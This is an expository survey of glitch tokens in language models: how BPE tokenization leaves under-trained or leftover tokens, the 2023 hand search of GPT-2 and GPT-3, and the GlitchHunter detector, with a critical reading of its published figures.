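# Automated detection of glitch tokens by running the model, and human review of the results

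## What glitch tokens are and how a model is tested for them

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally, often so badly that the model cannot even repeat it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, asked Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat the string "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", and it answered "hello world". A single space can determine whether the problem appears. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give the example of a model that described a fort-building game when the question contained "fortawesome", and the relevant icon library when it contained "fort awesome". These strings look nearly identical to a person, but the way text reaches the model makes them separate inputs.

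### How text becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, using only those in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, and the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 4 models has 262,144.

Most developers let an algorithm, byte-pair encoding (BPE), build this list from a sample of text. BPE starts from single characters or bytes and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. It fuses the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and goes on until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Take an invented text in which "token" occurs ten times, "taken" five times, "to" three times and "key" twice, and suppose that no pair may cross a space. The word "token" then grows like this:

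| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "token" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | t · o · k · e · n |
| 1 | k + e | 17 | t · o · ke · n |
| 2 | ke + n | 15 | t · o · ken |
| 3 | t + o | 13 | to · ken |
| 4 | to + ken | 10 | token |

Two more merges, "t" with "a" and then "ta" with "ken", make "taken" a single token as well. The fragment "ken" then no longer appears as a separate token in this text, although it occurred fifteen times when BPE created it. It stays in the vocabulary because ordinary BPE never deletes an entry. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them.

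The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of learned numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B-chat). It uses the embeddings of the text so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Jack is a boy, Jane is a", which the model completes with "girl". To repeat a token, a model has to identify the token from its embedding and then give it the highest probability as output, and either step can fail.

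### Why some tokens are under-trained

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller body of text than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's gets a token that receives little or no training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained and describe how training affects them. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in that step's text. The input embedding of an absent token stays near its starting value, or moves towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Training also keeps lowering the output probability of tokens that are never the correct next token.

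In tests by Land and Bartolo, each model that borrowed a tokenizer had more glitch tokens than the models the tokenizer came from. They took the 2% of each vocabulary whose weights looked least trained and prompted the models with those tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data. Of 999 tokens, 200 failed in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, including SolidGoldMagikarp, the best-known find of an earlier search by hand. Two sizes of GPT-2 had 49 and 67 failures. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and model on the same dataset, had 10 failures among 993 tokens, while OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, had 175. The models also differ in size and training recipe, so this is not a controlled experiment.

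A lopsided sample causes similar problems. BPE counts occurrences regardless of where they come from, so one repetitive file is enough to produce a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to a single document that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names with the filler text "Lorem ipsum", misspelled "Lorem ipum". Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, followed one of these tokens back through its merges and found that many of its building blocks were under-trained too, because the typo makes them useless as well. The problem can also affect tokens that join a vocabulary early. In a tokenizer that Chizhov and colleagues trained, names from one PHP project became tokens within the first 5,000 merges.

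Then there are the fragments that merging leaves behind, like "ken" above. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives the example of "entucky", which is redundant once "Kentucky" has its own token. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common such leftovers are. For each token they calculated the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is the number of times the token stands alone in a large corpus of English web text and F₂ the number of times it occurs inside a longer token. For "ken" in the invented text, R is 0/15. A low ratio alone would also catch useful word parts, so Sun and colleagues added a condition on the token's neighbours. Little besides "e", "es", "ed" and "ing" follows "includ", whereas almost anything can follow the prefix "re". Between 4% and 10% of the English entries in six widely used tokenizers, including those of GPT, Llama-3 and Qwen, met both conditions.

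Such fragments do reach models in practice. In one example, "assembly" is a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" makes the tokenizer produce the rare piece "sembly".

### Cause and symptom

Under-training can cause a token to fail a probe, which is a prompt that tests how a model handles one token. A token can have either condition without the other, although much of the literature treats "under-trained token" and "glitch token" as synonyms.

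Many tokens that look poorly trained pass the test. Using counts shared by OLMo's developers, Land and Bartolo found that the model's weights closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. Even so, 818 of the 993 tokens that looked least trained did not fail their prompts. Some of the 818 may still cause trouble elsewhere, because a token failed only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found only mild harm from rare fragments. When they added misspellings that forced such fragments into questions for Qwen3-8B, its score fell by 1.78 points out of 100. Once they had removed the fragments from the tokenizer, the drop was 0.82 points.

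Tokens that occurred in training can also fail these tests. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, has a marker for the start of a text that clearly occurred in training, yet the highest probability Land and Bartolo could get the model to assign it was about one in a hundred million. They list tokens that appear only in inputs among the cases where a repetition prompt is unreliable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". Such a common word probably didn't lack training. It is more likely that a model that receives the word as a single token has no direct access to its letters. GPT-4 failed to repeat an offensive word because it refused to, which is a result of its safety training rather than the token's embedding.

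### The three standard probes

Li and colleagues tested each token with three tasks, and later studies have largely kept them.

| Probe | What the prompt asks for | Expected answer for "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same string again | Hello |
| Spelling | The string with a hyphen between letters | H-e-l-l-o |
| Length | The number of characters | 5 |

The wording around the token is a fixed template. Li and colleagues put three solved examples before each question. They also wrote the opening words of the reply, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", to keep the model from refusing or misunderstanding the question. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose its most probable next token, and ran every experiment five times. A token that failed any one of the tasks counted as a glitch token. Some wrong answers were far off, as when Llama-2-7B-chat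 spelled "atform", a fragment of "platform", as F-A-R-M-T-B. Others were close, such as a length of 7 for the six-letter "Bitmap".

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, the version in current use. *GlitchPatch*, by the same group, uses it again with scoring rules that a program can apply: the repeated string must match byte for byte, the spelled characters must be in the right order, and the number in the reply must equal the character count. Several other methods first filter out entries poorly suited to such prompts, such as control markers, tokens that ordinary text never produces, and tokens that hold only part of a character.

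### What a tester needs access to

Every probe requires inference, which means running the trained model on an input. The stored weights may indicate that a token had little training, but they don't show how the model will reply. Probing a whole vocabulary is slow, and Li and colleagues needed between four and eleven hours per model to probe every token of eight open models. Most detection methods therefore shortlist candidates using a signal that is faster to compute, and probe only those.

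Probing only requires sending prompts and reading replies, so it also works on closed models. Land and Bartolo put suspect tokens in a Python list of supposed passwords and asked commercial models to reformat the list without altering any of the passwords. The tester also has to know or guess which strings are tokens. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some suspects were already known from open models that share one of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mishandled many of these suspects. No accurate tokenizer was available for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and suspects taken from the Claude 2 tokenizer had no effect on them.

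Drawing up the shortlist usually requires more access to the model. GlitchHunter (Li and colleagues) and Magikarp (Land and Bartolo) read the embeddings, which are part of the model's weights. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it processes a prompt. Hooks, which are small pieces of inserted code, copy these values out of each layer during the first pass. GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues) uses embeddings and gradients, which indicate how the model's output would change if an embedding shifted slightly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain all of these, but a customer of a closed model normally gets none of them.

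### Precision, recall and the choice of test

Two figures describe how good a list of flagged tokens is. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the method flagged. If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong flags (false positives) and FN the number of glitch tokens that the method missed, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

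Suppose that 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 fail a full test, and that a detector flags 40 tokens, 30 of which are among the 50. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Suppose the tester then adopts a narrower definition, under which only 20 tokens count as glitch tokens, and 18 of those are on the detector's list. The same list now has a precision of 18/40, or 45%, and a recall of 18/20, or 90%.

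Researchers do use definitions that differ this much. Li and colleagues flag a token if the model fails any of three tasks with it. Wu and colleagues count a token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different templates, because the result of a single prompt can depend on its exact wording. Zhang and colleagues used one repetition prompt with no solved examples, and Llama-2-7B-chat failed it for 6,425 of its 32,000 tokens. For the same model, Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter correctly flagged roughly 1,494 tokens, a recall of 65%. That implies a total of about 2,300 by their test, even though the model could fail on any of three tasks. The solved examples and the ready-made opening of the reply probably account for part of the gap.

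In current models, the number of glitch tokens found also depends on the test. In Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues counted 16,884 tokens that fail the repetition probe, 23,706 that fail the repetition or spelling probe, and 29,451 that fail at least one of the three probes.

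## The 2023 search of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by hand

The search that turned up " SolidGoldMagikarp" began as part of another project. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, were developing a way to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen reply. As Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the method relies on related tokens having similar embeddings. They saw this when they grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with GPT-3.

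### Odd tokens near the centre

An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2, that gives the coordinates of a point. K-means clustering sorts these points into a chosen number of groups, each around a centre that is the average of its members. To see what a group had in common, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centre. Over many runs they kept getting the same handful of strings, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". (An opening space is part of the token.) These tokens had no visible connection with the groups, and the algorithm had usually not put them in those groups.

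Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average embedding of all 50,257 tokens, not the closest to zero as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. In GPT-J, the mean distance from this average is 1.003. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it, the fifth closest token after Rumbelow and Watkins removed 143 padding entries. A reader later explained to them that one token can turn up for so many groups because of hubness, an effect in which a few points near the middle of a space with many dimensions tend to be close neighbours of a great many others.

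Closeness to the centre looked like a sign of missing training, because the odd tokens might have stayed near their starting values. But in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported the reverse for GPT-2 XL, where the odd tokens tend to lie farthest from the centre and the closest ones are everyday tokens such as " It" and " That". They thought different starting values might explain this. In an online exchange with Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is one of the tokens, Watkins added that glitch tokens occur at all distances from the centre, and that very common tokens such as "advertisement" can be just as close to it.

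OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could examine them, even though GPT-3 gave the strangest replies. Researchers chose the first candidates by their distance from the centre of the embeddings, and the evidence that these were glitch tokens came from prompts. GlitchHunter, a later automatic detector, is based on clustering.

### What the models replied

Web searches for the strings turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked about them in ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of the prompt "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", with small differences in wording and quotation marks. ChatGPT had no temperature setting and changed from day to day, so they did most of the testing on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, at temperature zero.

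| Kind of failure | Token in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | StreamerBot | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | StreamerBot | "You're a jerk." |
| Wrong word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| A different glitch token | EStreamFrame | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Unrequested spelling | oreAndOnline | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Odd remark | MpServer | "We are not amused." |

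Some patterns in these replies were never explained. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble.

The two replies to "StreamerBot" came from the same prompt. At temperature zero the reply should never vary, but with these tokens it often did. For " guiActiveUn" the replies "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." came up about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. These errors can differ slightly between runs, which normally doesn't change the reply because one next token is much more probable than the others. If a model has learned almost nothing about a token in the prompt, several continuations may be almost equally probable, and then a tiny error can change which one it picks.

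The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Watkins (2024) recalls in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* that replacing single quotation marks with double ones could produce a completely different reply.

GPT-2 and GPT-J had no training in following instructions and almost never complied with such requests. For these models Rumbelow and Watkins used a prompt with three solved examples, and they tested ordinary words and random strings for comparison. The number of correct repetitions was:

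| Model | 85 suspect tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-2 small failed to repeat 18 of the 100 ordinary words, so a single failure in that model is weak evidence of a glitch. GPT-2 XL repeated half of the suspect tokens correctly. A token can therefore be a glitch token in one model and not in another with the same vocabulary.

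### Headless fragments and true glitch tokens

To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins prompted davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each token in the vocabulary. They compared the replies with the tokens by pattern matching, ignoring capitals and quotation marks, which ruled out all but a few thousand. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This left 374 tokens, of which they called 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused".

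Most of the 241 tokens are pieces of familiar words that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It could easily be made to write the fragment as part of something longer, but not by itself. *The “spelling miracle”* (Watkins, 2023) calls tokens that lack the beginning of a word "headless", and the longer tokens that contain them their "mother" tokens. GPT-3 also supplied the missing beginning when Watkins asked for spellings, and began to spell "pected" as E-X-P-E-C-T.

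Watkins also tried to quantify the problem by running repetition prompts many times over the entire vocabulary and measuring how often GPT-3 or GPT-J reproduced each token. He remarked that the models' failure to repeat headless tokens like "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately" seemed to be a separate phenomenon from their failure to repeat what he called the true glitch tokens, like " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd".

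A repetition score doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer, because it records only whether the reply matches the token. Suppose a model is asked to repeat "bsite" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", and in all twelve versions of the prompt it answers "website" to the first and "distribute" to the second. Both tokens score 0 out of 12, but "website" shows that the model has learned which word the fragment belongs to, while "distribute" has no visible connection with the string. To see the difference, someone has to read the wrong answers or write another rule for sorting them.

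The boundary between the two categories is unclear. " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear on both the published list of "merely confused" tokens and the expanded list of "weird" ones. The model may also have learned something about what a true glitch token refers to. When Watkins had GPT-3 spell " gmaxwell", one of the most probable beginnings was G-R-E-G, Maxwell's first name.

### Tracing the tokens to their sources

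Many of the strings looked like scraps of web pages and log files. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text of this kind and then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. With the help of readers, they traced a large share of the list:

- " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl" come from the names of Reddit users who posted ever higher numbers in a forum devoted to counting. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, identified the last as probably davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there.
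- "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable" come from the code behind online shops.
- " attRot" is a variable in the game Kerbal Space Program, and "ForgeModLoader" appears in Minecraft logs. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" are from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

It was harder to establish why a particular string had become a token and then caused trouble. " gmaxwell" and " petertodd" are the usernames of two Bitcoin developers who know each other. Maxwell suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had contained masses of spam attacking them both, and that someone removed it before training. The writer Gwern objected that the GPT-2 paper mentions no such earlier dataset, and that ChatGPT could describe both men when given their full names. The second objection is weaker, since a full name consists of different tokens from the username. Gwern accepted that the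 two names probably had some common cause.

In 2024 a writer using the name Lao Mein went through the strings that were still unexplained. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of it. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* describes how Lao Mein split all 20,610 files into tokens, recorded which tokens each file contained, and read the passages around the rare ones. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare in the collection, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" did not occur at all.

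One of the unexplained strings was " practition", which Lao Mein took up in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024). It occurred in 13 files, mostly through misspellings such as "practitioneer", words broken across lines, and rare forms such as "practitioning". The token " practitioner" occurred in 9,942. The fragment is a leftover of byte-pair encoding, like "entucky". Other fragments gave a rough idea of how rare a token has to be:

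| Fragment | Files containing it | Behaviour in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | Glitches |
| "ortunately" | 14 | Glitches |
| " volunte" | 34 | Mostly normal |
| " behavi" | 65 | Mostly normal |

*Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* puts the limit below which some tokens start to glitch at about 15, based on a handful of examples from one model. The finding complicates Watkins's distinction, because "ortunately" was one of his headless fragments and " practition" was on the list of weird tokens. A rare enough fragment may behave like any other token the model has hardly seen.

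Token numbers were another clue, because byte-pair encoding numbers tokens in the order it creates them. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40,240 to 40,242. This suggests that the two shorter strings hardly ever occurred outside the longest one, so the tokenizer would almost never produce them on their own. Neighbouring numbers can also indicate a shared source. "natureconservancy" is number 41,380 and "assetsadobe" is 41,383. "assetsadobe" does not occur in OpenWebText, but when Lao Mein prompted GPT-2 with it, the model always continued it into the address of a photograph on the website of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity. GPT-2's training text must have included that address, so a token that is absent from OpenWebText was not necessarily absent from GPT-2's training text.

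Lao Mein eventually found a source for every string that Rumbelow and Watkins had left unidentified, except "?????-?????-" and its shorter form "?????-". The counts also showed a clear exception to the rule that glitch tokens are rare. The punctuation token ".[" is on the 2023 list, but it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in references. Lao Mein argued that whether a token becomes a glitch token depends on how much information it gives about the surrounding text, and that GPT-2 learns to ignore tokens that give little. Alternatively, ".[" may never have belonged on the list.

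### Limits of the search

A program could send the prompts and discard the correct replies, but people had to judge the rest. One pass of the twelve prompts over 133 tokens produces 1,596 replies, and Rumbelow and Watkins often ran the same prompt several times. One pass over the whole vocabulary would take 603,084 prompts, and one over Gemma 4's vocabulary would take more than three million.

The search did not produce a definition of a glitch token that others could apply. Rumbelow and Watkins called their process "somewhat ad hoc" and their working definition "somewhat fuzzy". The tokens seemed to glitch to different degrees, with no obvious cutoff. Their list grew from 73 tokens to 133 and then 141. They did not consider it definitive, but some software for testing models still uses it.

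Rumbelow and Watkins at first called the tokens "unspeakable" because they believed that GPT-3 could not output them. After trying many more prompts, Watkins found that it could output every one. The models changed during 2023. Early in the year, davinci-instruct-beta answered a request to repeat "?????-?????-" with an insult every time. By the end of the year, Watkins got the insult in only about 3% of runs and a correct repetition in the rest.

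ChatGPT stopped failing on the known tokens around 14 February 2023. This looked at first like a deliberate repair, but Watkins later thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched to a model with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, in which most of the old strings were no longer single tokens. A new vocabulary can remove old glitch tokens and still contain some. In June 2023 Willison noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

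OpenAI shut down all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody can now rerun the tests that produced the best-known replies. Land and Bartolo published their detector four months later and wrote that a consistent way of identifying glitch tokens "has been missing".

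## How GlitchHunter clusters tokens and tests samples

In April 2024, a month before Land and Bartolo published Magikarp, Li and colleagues released GlitchHunter, a detector with a written rule for what counts as a glitch token. The rule starts from the broad idea that a glitch token spoils a model's answers across the tasks a user might set. For example, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, answered a question about "TheNitrome" with a description of curry. When the question had a space after "The", the model correctly described the game studio Nitrome. Testing every task is impossible, so GlitchHunter uses the repetition, spelling and length probes as proxies for the rest.

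### The glitch score

A token earns one point for each probe that the model answers as expected. Its glitch score is the total with a minus sign in front:

C = −(repetition + spelling + length).

A higher score is therefore worse. Li and colleagues set the threshold at −2, and the rule flags every token whose score reaches it.

| Probes passed | Glitch score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | Normal token |
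| 2 | −2 | Glitch token |
| 1 | −1 | Glitch token |
| 0 | 0 | Glitch token |

A wrong length alone is therefore enough to flag a token. Llama-2-13B-chat gave the length of "findViewById" as 11 instead of 12. Even if the model repeats and spells this token perfectly, the score is −2 and the token joins the list. A miscount like this is weak evidence of a badly trained embedding, because the model has no direct access to the letters. Li and colleagues do not report how many of their flagged tokens failed only the length probe. When Tang and colleagues later tested Qwen3.8-27B, 5,745 of the 29,451 flagged tokens failed only that probe.

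The repetition template also has an error in one of its three solved examples. The example asks for the string "#%$! (the quotation mark is part of the string) but gives the answer as "#%!, without the dollar sign. This may be only a misprint. If the models received the same example, it showed them a wrong repetition of a punctuation string, and punctuation strings were a large part of what they failed on.

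### Seven models and 7,895 flagged tokens

Before building the detector, Li and colleagues ran the probes on seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama-2-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. These models use three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total, and the probes flagged 7,895 tokens. In the paper's introduction, Li and colleagues attribute these tokens to the repetition task, but in the method section they count a failure in any of the three tasks.

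Three of the authors then sorted the tokens by form. Each worked alone at first, and afterwards they met to settle differences and revise the categories. They ended up with five types, whose shares varied widely between models:

| Type | Example | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 2.88% | 20.00% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6.31% | 27.42% |
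| No letters at all | }}^ | 47.59% | 5.04% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | \GeneratedValue | 34.81% | 1.94% |
| Characters outside basic English text | réalis | 8.41% | 45.60% |

Li and colleagues call the last type "special tokens", a term that usually means control markers. More than four fifths of the tokens on GPT-4's list are punctuation, alone or mixed with letters, and many of these look like computer code. Nearly half of the tokens on Llama-2-7B-chat's list contain accented letters or other non-English characters.

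The same three people sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms. Some answers were small spelling mistakes, as when GPT-3.5-Turbo repeated "romatic" as "romantic". Others had no visible connection with the token, as when Llama-2-7B-chat repeated "boldsymbol" as "enburg". The other three symptoms were echoed instructions, random characters, and statements that the model could not do the task, including refusals. Random characters made up 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's repetition failures and 30% of those of Llama-2-7B-chat. Every wrong length counted as an unrelated answer, even when it was off by one.

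People did this sorting by hand, and GlitchHunter records only whether a token passes or fails. Replies to flagged tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure agreement among the three sorters. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and it came to 0.90 for the symptoms and 0.89 for the token types. But Kendall's W compares rankings, and the p-values reported with it are 0.022 and 0.028. A p-value is the probability of agreement at least this strong if the sorters had ranked at random. With thousands of tokens and a W of 0.9, it would be practically zero. Values around 0.02 or 0.03 fit a comparison of only five or six items, perhaps the five categories ranked by size. So the figures probably don't show that the three people put the same tokens in the same categories. They also don't measure whether a token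 belonged on the list, because the tokens had already been selected using the probes.

The lists of flagged tokens differed even between models with the same vocabulary. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had 1,827 flagged tokens in common, 65% of the tokens flagged in either model. The two Llama-2 models shared 1,070, or 34%. A tester therefore can't reuse one model's list for another, and needs a more efficient way to make a list for each model.

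### Clustering and sampling

Li and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the embeddings. They used UMAP, a method that flattens long lists of numbers into positions on a plane, to plot the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B-chat. Most flagged tokens lay close together in patches. If one token in a neighbourhood is a glitch token, its neighbours are then worth testing, and a neighbourhood that shows no failures can be left alone. GlitchHunter turns this into a loop:

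1. Link every token to the 50 tokens with the most similar embeddings.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Probe a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster.
4. Keep the whole cluster if the sample contains a glitch token, and otherwise discard the whole cluster.
5. Build a new network from the remaining tokens and start again. Stop when a round discards nothing.

The links in the network have different strengths. If d is the distance between tokens i and j, the weight of their link is

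w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance from token i to its nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale that the program sets separately for each token. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. If it lies at a distance of 1.0 and σ is 0.2, another neighbour at a distance of 1.2 has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The program chooses σ so that the weights of a token's 50 links add up to log₂ 50, about 5.64. A token in an empty region thus has links as strong in total as a token in a crowded one.

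For the second step, GlitchHunter uses the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in networks. It starts with each token in its own cluster, then moves tokens and merges clusters so that strong links fall inside clusters rather than between them. Li and colleagues set the resolution, which controls how finely the algorithm divides the network, to 75. They preferred Leiden to k-means, the method used in the 2023 discovery, because the result of k-means depends heavily on the starting positions of its cluster centres.

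Take an invented vocabulary of 200 tokens, 20 of which are glitch tokens. One run might go like this:

| Round | Cluster | Tokens | Glitch tokens | Tested | Failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 15 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | B | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Discard |
| 1 | C | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | D | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Discard |
| 2 | E | 20 | 14 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
| 2 | F | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Discard |
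| 2 | G | 40 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Discard |
| 3 | H | 20 | 14 | 1 | 1 | Keep |

The second round divides the 100 tokens in clusters A and C into E, F and G, and keeps only E. The third round finds a single cluster and discards nothing, so the loop ends with 20 tokens, 14 of them glitch tokens. Precision and recall are both 70%, and the program has tested 16 tokens instead of 200.

The six missing glitch tokens were in clusters B, F and G, where the samples happened to contain only normal tokens. The program never returns to a cluster it has discarded, so it can't recover tokens lost this way. The risk depends on how tightly the glitch tokens are packed. Suppose a cluster has 100 tokens and the program tests five. If ten are glitch tokens, there is a 58% chance that the sample contains none of them. If 50 are, the chance is below 3%. Tokens also have to survive every round, so the program will usually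 discard a glitch token early if its embedding lies among those of ordinary words.

However, anyone who programs the algorithm as printed will get a detector that flags the entire vocabulary. The printed rule keeps a cluster if the share of failures in the sample is at least a threshold r, and Li and colleagues set r to 0. A share can't be negative, so every cluster passes and the first round discards nothing. In the toy example, the output would be all 200 tokens, with a precision of 10%. The accompanying text describes clusters whose share "surpasses" the threshold, which requires at least one failure, so the sign in the printed rule is probably a mistake.

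### Results on eight models

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models, four of which were not in the earlier study. They averaged the number of correct flags over repeated runs.

| Model | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Time, GlitchHunter | Time, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 206 | 100% | 58.91% | 108 min | 361 min |
| GPT-2 XL | 220 | 100% | 63.15% | 74 min | 372 min |
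| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,494 | 100% | 65.03% | 107 min | 332 min |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1,445 | 100% | 65.48% | 73 min | 341 min |
| ChatGLM-6B | 551 | 100% | 44.68% | 74 min | 644 min |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 3,677 | 95.51% | 69.45% | 124 min | 237 min |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 600 | 100% | 59.09% | 61 min | 360 min |
| Vicuna-13B | 1,248 | 100% | 79.83% | 41 min | 272 min |
| Average | 1,180 | 99.44% | 63.20% | 83 min | 365 min |

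Two of the published numbers need correcting. The paper states an average running time of 72 minutes and 41 seconds, but its times for the eight models average 82 minutes and 41 seconds. One digit is evidently wrong, and the time saved over a full test is 77% rather than the stated 80%. The journal version gives a recall of 65.48% for ChatGLM-6B, the same as for Llama-2-13B-chat. The preprint by Li and colleagues gives 44.68%, and only that value produces the stated average of 63.20%.

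GlitchHunter's saving in tokens was similar to its saving in time. It used 0.54 million tokens per model on average, against 2.03 million for a full test. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the full test used 1.28 million tokens, or 40 for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. That is about the length of one short question and its answer, and shorter than the printed repetition prompt with its solved examples. Unless the count leaves out the prompts, the timed tests probably used a single probe without solved examples, and a full test with all three printed prompts would use several times as many tokens.

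ChatGLM2-6B was the only model with false positives. Li and colleagues attribute them to its vocabulary, which is half the size of its predecessor's, while the embeddings have the same length. They suggest that this packs the tokens more densely. This explanation is doubtful, because fewer points in a space with the same number of dimensions would normally lie farther apart.

#### What the precision figure measures

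A precision of 100% is surprising for a method that keeps whole clusters after testing one token in twenty, because every surviving cluster would have to consist entirely of glitch tokens. The result would be easier to explain if the program also tested each remaining token at the end and removed those that passed, a step missing from the printed algorithm. In the toy example, this would take 20 more tests and raise precision from 70% to 100%, while recall would stay at 70%.

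Such high precision would follow almost automatically from how Li and colleagues scored the detector. They compared its output with the "ground truth from our previous study", a list that the probes had produced. A token that GlitchHunter flags for failing a probe will also be on the reference list for failing the same probe, unless the model changes its answer. High precision therefore shows that the test is repeatable, but not that the flagged tokens would fail under another template or that a person who read the replies would call them glitches.

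The GPT-2 results suggest an even closer dependence. Li and colleagues appear to have scored both GPT-2 models against a list made with a different model. Dividing the number of correct flags by the recall gives the length of the reference list, which is 349 for both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The match is odd because Rumbelow and Watkins had found that GPT-2 XL could repeat far more of their suspect tokens than GPT-2 small. The study's list for text-davinci-003, which has the same vocabulary, also contains 349 tokens. The published percentages for its five types correspond to 28, 91, 127, 59 and 44 tokens, which add up to that total.

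Even so, GlitchHunter had no false positives on either model. GPT-2 small sometimes fails to repeat ordinary English words, so a detector that relied on its replies should have flagged at least a few tokens that text-davinci-003 handled well. More likely, the sampling step looked up each token in the same list later used to score the results. The published figures can't prove this, but for these two models they are hard to explain any other way.

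#### Whether clustering helps

Recall is more informative, although it also depends on the reference list. Li and colleagues compared GlitchHunter with three simpler methods. One used k-means with 50 clusters and flagged the whole cluster nearest the centre of the embeddings. Its precision averaged 30% and its recall 24%. Another flagged a random half of the vocabulary, and the third did the same after removing common English words.

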